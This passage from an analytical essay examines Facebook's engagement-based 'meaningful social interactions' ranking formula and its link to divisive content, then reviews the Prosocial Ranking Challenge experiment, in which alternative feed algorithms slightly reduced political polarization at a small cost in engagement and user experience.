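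In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that political parties in Europe had described a similar effect. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party has a reason to blame an algorithm for its attacks on opponents. Still, the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

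Some of the press coverage went further than this evidence. Hagey and Horwitz's headline says that the platform "got angrier", but the documents they describe contain staff warnings, correlations and complaints, not a measurement of anger across Facebook before and after the change. Merrill and Oremus's headline contrasts five points for anger with one for a like, but "love" and the other emoji reactions were worth five points too, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out. People also clicked "love" about 26 times as often as "angry". The five points for anger did more harm because angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts.

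The documents also vary in authority. A former Facebook employee told Platformer that many of the documents were casual posts by staff who had no part in the decisions (*The Facebook Papers' missing piece*). The memos that report data deserve more trust than the comment threads beneath them.

Outside research hasn't settled the political effects. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of posts by local US parties. Total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought ranking changes might be responsible but said the cause was hard to establish.

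### The fixes and Facebook's defense

Facebook's staff proposed several fixes. One was to limit "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Another was to remove "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on as they passed from user to user. In early tests on political and health posts, reducing this boost reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

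Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. Stepanov wrote in her memo that he was open to testing this, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for well-being, but was now unwilling to reduce a known harm if doing so would materially lower MSI.

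The company went further in countries where it feared violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a month-long test of three measures: slowing posts that were spreading quickly, demoting deep reshares, and removing the downstream boost for all subjects. A staff member commented that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. These measures don't require software to judge what a post means, which it did poorly in many of those countries.

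Facebook was slower to reduce the weight of the angry reaction. It cut all emoji reactions from five points to four in 2018, rejected a worldwide plan in 2019 to give different emojis different values, and reduced "angry" to zero only in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is better evidence than the earlier correlations because it follows an actual change, although Facebook adjusted other weights around the same time. It also suggests that the company had tolerated the harm for years without gaining anything.

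Facebook defended the 2018 change. A spokeswoman told Metz that it wasn't a "sea change", since likes, comments and shares had counted before, and that the company had tested versions of it three times before launch. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from October 2021, Facebook told staff that it had made the change because of research linking contact with friends and family to well-being. The memo's main argument is that one platform's ranking can't explain polarization across society, which began rising in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media use is high. That is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook is the chief cause of polarization, but it doesn't address the narrower finding by the company's own researchers that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for being divisive.

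Facebook has since changed its ranking many times. It announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) that it would use survey answers to favor links that people were likely to find worth their time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines later changes that made news less prominent. Meta now says it uses more than 100 prediction models for posts from friends, groups and pages that a user follows. A post now ranks lower if the system predicts that someone will react angrily to it. But the predictions Meta uses most include whether a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post and how many further comments the user's own comment or share will bring. The "worth your time" prediction is in the next most used group.

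YouTube still says that it uses both engagement and surveys. Goodrow wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. It then predicts these ratings for everyone else.

### From well-being to a count of comments

Facebook treated active use as a proxy for well-being, treated meaningful social interactions (MSI) as a proxy for active use, and measured MSI with weighted reactions and comments. The evidence linking active use to well-being was weaker than the company's summary suggested. The benefits in the Carnegie Mellon study came from one-to-one contact, especially with close friends, and posting updates to everyone wasn't enough. Ginsberg and Burke also cited a survey in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental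 health, although liking a post is hardly passive.

Later research has given little support to the distinction between active and passive use. In 2022, Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens reviewed 40 survey studies and found that most did not show the expected links between active use and better well-being, or between passive use and worse well-being. Godard and Holtzman combined 141 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the associations were negligible. Optimizing for active use might therefore have done little for well-being, even with a perfect measure of it.

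Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric (MSI) was also an imperfect measure of well-being. Facebook took a finding about conversations between close friends and applied it, with less weight, to interactions in groups and between strangers. The most serious flaw was probably that MSI gave comments a high value regardless of their content. Publishers and political parties then learned to write posts that people would argue about, as Goodhart's law would predict. Because these arguments raised the score, MSI could not reveal the problem, and Facebook learned of it from separate surveys and complaints.

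### Two readings of the failure

On one reading, MSI failed because Facebook left out most of the process Stray recommends. Facebook asked 69,000 people how they valued different kinds of feedback, but there is no sign that it asked them whether MSI was the right goal. It also didn't publish its results, so the public didn't learn until 2021 about problems that staff had identified in 2018. If publishers, political parties and users had seen those findings at the time, they could have pressed for a different formula.

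Facebook did evaluate the change, which this reading doesn't easily explain. Its researchers surveyed users, ran experiments, found harm within a year and proposed remedies. Facebook lacked a reason to act on this knowledge when engagement was at stake, more than it lacked the knowledge itself.

The other reading of MSI is that companies will choose well-being goals that suit the business, and will protect the business when the two conflict. The timing of the change, the use of posting experiments to set the weights and Zuckerberg's answer to Stepanov all fit this reading, as does an earlier episode. The Wall Street Journal (2020) reported that senior executives had largely shelved internal research on polarization and had weakened or blocked efforts to apply it. Facebook's policy chief had called attempts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic".

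Companies will evidently accept some losses. Facebook gave up 50 million hours a day of people's time in 2017 and removed the downstream boost for political and health posts, and YouTube kept its tabloid policy while watch time was down. These cases don't show how large a loss companies would accept, or for how long.

Both readings could be true, since a company that puts engagement first has good reason to skip consultation and keep its results private, but they have different implications for the proposal. If the missing steps explain the failure, then the failure isn't evidence against the proposal. But the same could be said of any other failure, because no company is likely to follow every step perfectly. Only a trial of the full process could count against the proposal, and the community and the platform would have to agree in advance on how much engagement the platform was prepared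 to lose.

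## Testing alternative algorithms on 9,386 people

Facebook's formula rewarded posts that people argued about but had no term for how arguing affected their relations with each other. After 2020, Stray's research focused on those relations, especially political polarization, which individual satisfaction scores don't capture.

In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) accepted that social media doesn't seem to be the main driver of national polarization, but argued that it could still be a useful place to intervene. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray described two experiments in which researchers asked people to stop using Facebook. Those who stopped became slightly less polarized in the United States but more polarized in Bosnia and Herzegovina, apparently because the people they knew offline there were so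 alike.

Showing people more posts from the other side can also backfire, so the 2021 paper suggests selecting for civility as well as diversity. It recommends that platforms keep measuring polarization with surveys such as the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. Platforms might have to include such a measure in the objective function to stop optimization from creating conflict as a side effect.

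The aim is better conflict, since democracies need disagreement. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri developed this idea in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). They distinguish disagreement about issues, which can be constructive, from affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and the other one. They worry most about the incentive to provoke, which influences the politicians and publishers in a person's community even if that person never goes online. They want public metrics that outsiders have agreed to in advance, as in the 2020 proposal, but they warn against optimizing strongly for an imperfect metric. This is more cautious than the 2021 paper.

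Hendrix raised the objection that this would make platforms an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray replied that free expression is important but has to be balanced against other values, such as a working democracy. That is reasonable, but it leaves open who should do the balancing.

### The contest and the experiment

In January 2024, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* offered $60,000 in prizes for ranking algorithms that might improve how people feel, what they know or how they get along. A panel of academics judged the entries. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an entry needed a plausible theory, an effect large enough to detect and a goal that seemed desirable. The experiment tested three winning algorithms and two from the research team. The people whose feeds would change had no say in the choice of algorithms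 or outcomes.

Stray, Baker and colleagues published the results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* in March 2026. The researchers didn't need the platforms' permission, because participants installed a Chrome extension. When a participant opened Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, the extension collected the first few dozen posts and sent their text to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared, but left advertisements where they were. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back unchanged, so that any delay was the same for everyone.

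Recruitment was difficult and cost over $400,000. About 255,000 people started a screening survey, and only those who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer could join. About 17,000 installed the extension, and the analysis included the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week. Nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after sign-up, so the people who left in the first week can't have left because of an alternative algorithm. The final sample was 62% Democratic or leaning Democratic.

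The researchers randomly assigned two-sevenths of the participants to the control group and one-seventh to each alternative algorithm. They surveyed people at sign-up, in the week before the November 2024 US presidential election, and just before the January 2025 inauguration. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the control group's change from the change among people with an altered feed. The IEEE standard suggests making the same comparison between non-users and users.

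The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The team's own two algorithms started on September 6, but technical problems delayed the other three until early October on X and Reddit and October 21 on Facebook. By the final survey, participants' feeds had been altered for only three to four months.

### The five algorithms

The two algorithms that the researchers chose themselves only reorder posts and comments. Both use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also helped to fund these two arms of the experiment. *Uprank Bridging* scores each post by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracts points for hostile content:

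score = b − ½m − ½t

Here b is the average of the six good qualities, m measures manipulative or divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and t measures toxicity, including insults and threats. In an invented example, a moving story about a hospital bill that blames the other party's voters has b = 0.50, m = 0.60 and t = 0.30. A dry explanation of the policy involved has b = 0.35, m = 0.10 and t = 0. *Uprank Bridging* ranks the story first. The second algorithm scores the story 0.05 and the explanation 0.30, which reverses the order.

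The three contest winners bring in posts from outside the user's feed. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the posts with ones that a language model classified as ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicts both average Republicans and average Democrats will find valuable, interesting and engaging. Its designers didn't systematically check those predictions against the views of real Republicans and Democrats. *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, on topics the user has seen before. These posts make up at most 15% of the feed.

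### Results

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) records that the researchers registered their main outcomes in advance, along with a plan to pool all five algorithms. The pooled algorithms lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD (p < 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time). The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. With the margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.05 SD.

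On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties narrowed by 1.48 points from about 40. This result is weaker than the abstract suggests, because it is significant only at p < 0.1. Stray and colleagues compare the change with the long-term rise in American polarization, about 0.6 points a year, and conclude that the algorithms reversed around two and a half years of it. Given the margin of error, the reversal could be anywhere from zero to five years.

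About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling warmer toward the other party, and the rest came from people feeling cooler toward their own, which is harder to count as an improvement in community life. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being. The researchers measured it with the WHO-5, a questionnaire that asks how often people have recently felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The estimated change was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, so an effect of more than about 0.04 SD in either direction is unlikely. The algorithms also had no detectable effect on empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it.

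People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The index for this was based on whether people reported recently having a meaningful connection, learning something useful, seeing something that affected them negatively or seeing content they considered bad for the world.

The results for each algorithm are below, with † marking those at p < 0.05.

| Algorithm | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Time on all three platforms (minutes a day) |
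|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.03 |
| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.19 |

*Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization significantly. The experiment was too small to distinguish the two Uprank versions from each other, so it can't show whether a bridging algorithm works better when it also demotes hostile posts. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline in user experience. The researchers suggest that news is often unpleasant, and that these algorithms may have crowded out posts people valued.

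Stray warned in 2020 that averages can hide differences between groups. Among Republicans and people leaning Republican, news knowledge fell by 0.15 SD (p < 0.01), the largest change in any of the survey outcomes, while Democrats showed no significant change. This may be a chance result, since there were so many subgroups to compare, but it deserves a follow-up because an algorithm meant to ease division shouldn't leave one side less informed.

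### Did the platforms lose engagement?

The paper's subtitle says that the algorithms reduced polarization "without sacrificing engagement". Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. Across all three platforms, people spent 0.19 minutes less a day, or about 11 seconds (p < 0.1). Stray says in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team doesn't know why X differed.

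The eleven-second loss is about 2% of the time participants spent on the three sites in the browser, which averaged less than nine minutes a day. YouTube's engineers once counted a gain of 0.2% in watch time as an improvement. The loss on Facebook was over 6%, more than the 5% that Facebook gave up in 2017, and Facebook would not benefit from the gain on X. Stafford makes a similar objection in *Another algorithm is possible*, noting that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that users welcomed a break from it.

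The pooled time figures also need some caution. They are almost identical to the results for the two Uprank algorithms alone, even though *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The simple average of the five effects on X is +0.13 minutes, compared with the reported +0.32. This may be because the method compares people on the same date and at the same stage of treatment, which could leave the three later algorithms without a matching control group.

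The claim holds up better for individual algorithms. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* lowered polarization with no significant loss of total time or decline in user experience, though it still reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day. Northwestern University (2026) reports similar results from a separate two-month experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network. More diverse feeds exposed people to less toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, but Bluesky's users lean left and the effects on their behavior were modest. It seems that a platform can reduce polarization a little with a small loss of engagement, and that on some platforms engagement may stay the same or even rise.

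### How solid is the polarization result?

The survey results on attitudes come from roughly 5,000 of the 9,386 people, because the analysis measures how each person changed and only about 53% answered at least one of the two follow-up surveys. The final survey had 3,739 respondents. People with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the control group, which makes serious bias less likely, but those who stayed may still differ from those who left. The estimate also averages both follow-up surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded between November and January.

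The researchers also tested many outcomes, so some could look significant by chance. A strict correction for ten primary outcomes would require p < 0.005. The decline in user experience meets that threshold, but the fall in polarization, at about p = 0.02, doesn't. The threshold is arguably too strict, since four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce polarization and all five estimates point in that direction. Changing the minimum time in the study to two days or two weeks makes little difference. But when the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment, the effect on polarization shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. The smaller sample may explain part of this, because excluding only people who used X for more than five minutes a week left the estimate at 0.027.

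*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) gives some support from other experiments. The researchers used a similar extension to change the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week during the 2024 campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and participants ended up 2.11 points warmer toward the other party than the control group. In a parallel experiment, it added such posts, and participants ended up 2.48 points colder. Results in both directions make it more believable that the content itself was responsible.

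Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 points as similar to these 2.1 points, but the 2.1 points are a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between the parties. If half of the 1.5-point change came from people feeling warmer toward the other party, as the index suggests, the comparable figure is about 0.7.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement either, though a study of that size could easily miss a small one. ScienceBlog reports that participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X.

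During the 2020 US election, larger studies by academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarization. Stray thinks they were the wrong changes because none of them selected for constructive content. This fits the 2021 paper's concern about exposure to the other side. Alternatively, the effects of ranking may be too small for most studies to detect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was designed to detect effects of 0.1 SD for each algorithm, more than twice as large as any effect on polarization it found, although its analysis was more precise than planned.

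### Would a whole platform see a bigger effect?

Short, one-off interventions, such as watching a video or talking to someone from the other party, have much larger effects at first. In a 2025 review, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood found an average improvement of 5.4 points on the thermometer, but they doubted that the effects last or that the methods could reach many people. A ranking change can reach every user and stay in place indefinitely. Stray calls its effects "permanent, and potentially compounding", which goes beyond the evidence. The researchers followed people for a few months while their feeds were still altered, and did not test what happened afterwards.

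Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these algorithms for everyone. Their most convincing reason is that the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. If half of a participant's use was on a phone, and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, full coverage would double the effect to about 0.05 SD, which is still small. They also expect that people who become less polarized will share less polarizing material, and that politicians and journalists will change what they write once constructive posts get more attention. This last effect is plausible, since political parties said they had become more negative on Facebook to suit its formula.

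But creators can also learn to score well on a classifier without becoming more constructive. The researchers had to drop a Jigsaw classifier for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length. On a real platform, writers might have discovered this before the engineers did. A browser experiment with a few thousand people gives creators no reason to game the system, so it can't show whether the benefits would last if they did. Ceren Budak, a co-author of the paper, discussed the project's reliance on toxicity scores and the difficulty of constructing its outcomes in an April 2026 lecture (Budak (2026), *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*).

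### What the experiment adds to the 2020 proposal

The experiment provides the published evaluation that Stray found lacking at Facebook and YouTube in 2020, and its researchers also reported the unwelcome result for user experience. The algorithms score the text of posts, but the experiment measures success by surveying people to see whether their attitudes have changed, so a post that scores well only because of a classifier error doesn't automatically improve the result.

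None of the algorithms optimized well-being, though, and four of the five aimed at polarization, so the null result on the WHO-5 is not evidence that a feed designed to improve well-being would fail. Making managers responsible for the outcome is half of Stray's central idea, and no company did that either.

The experiment also didn't let a community choose the metric, and its results show why that choice matters. People became slightly less hostile to the other party but had slightly worse experiences online. Communities might disagree about whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, and none had authorized the researchers to make it.

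Stray says the team expects to write at least two more papers from the data, which include 196 million posts and comments whose text it has not yet analyzed. Some team members are also building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. GreenEarth would put the algorithms into everyday use, but only for people who seek them out, and Stray's original argument was that most people never change the default.
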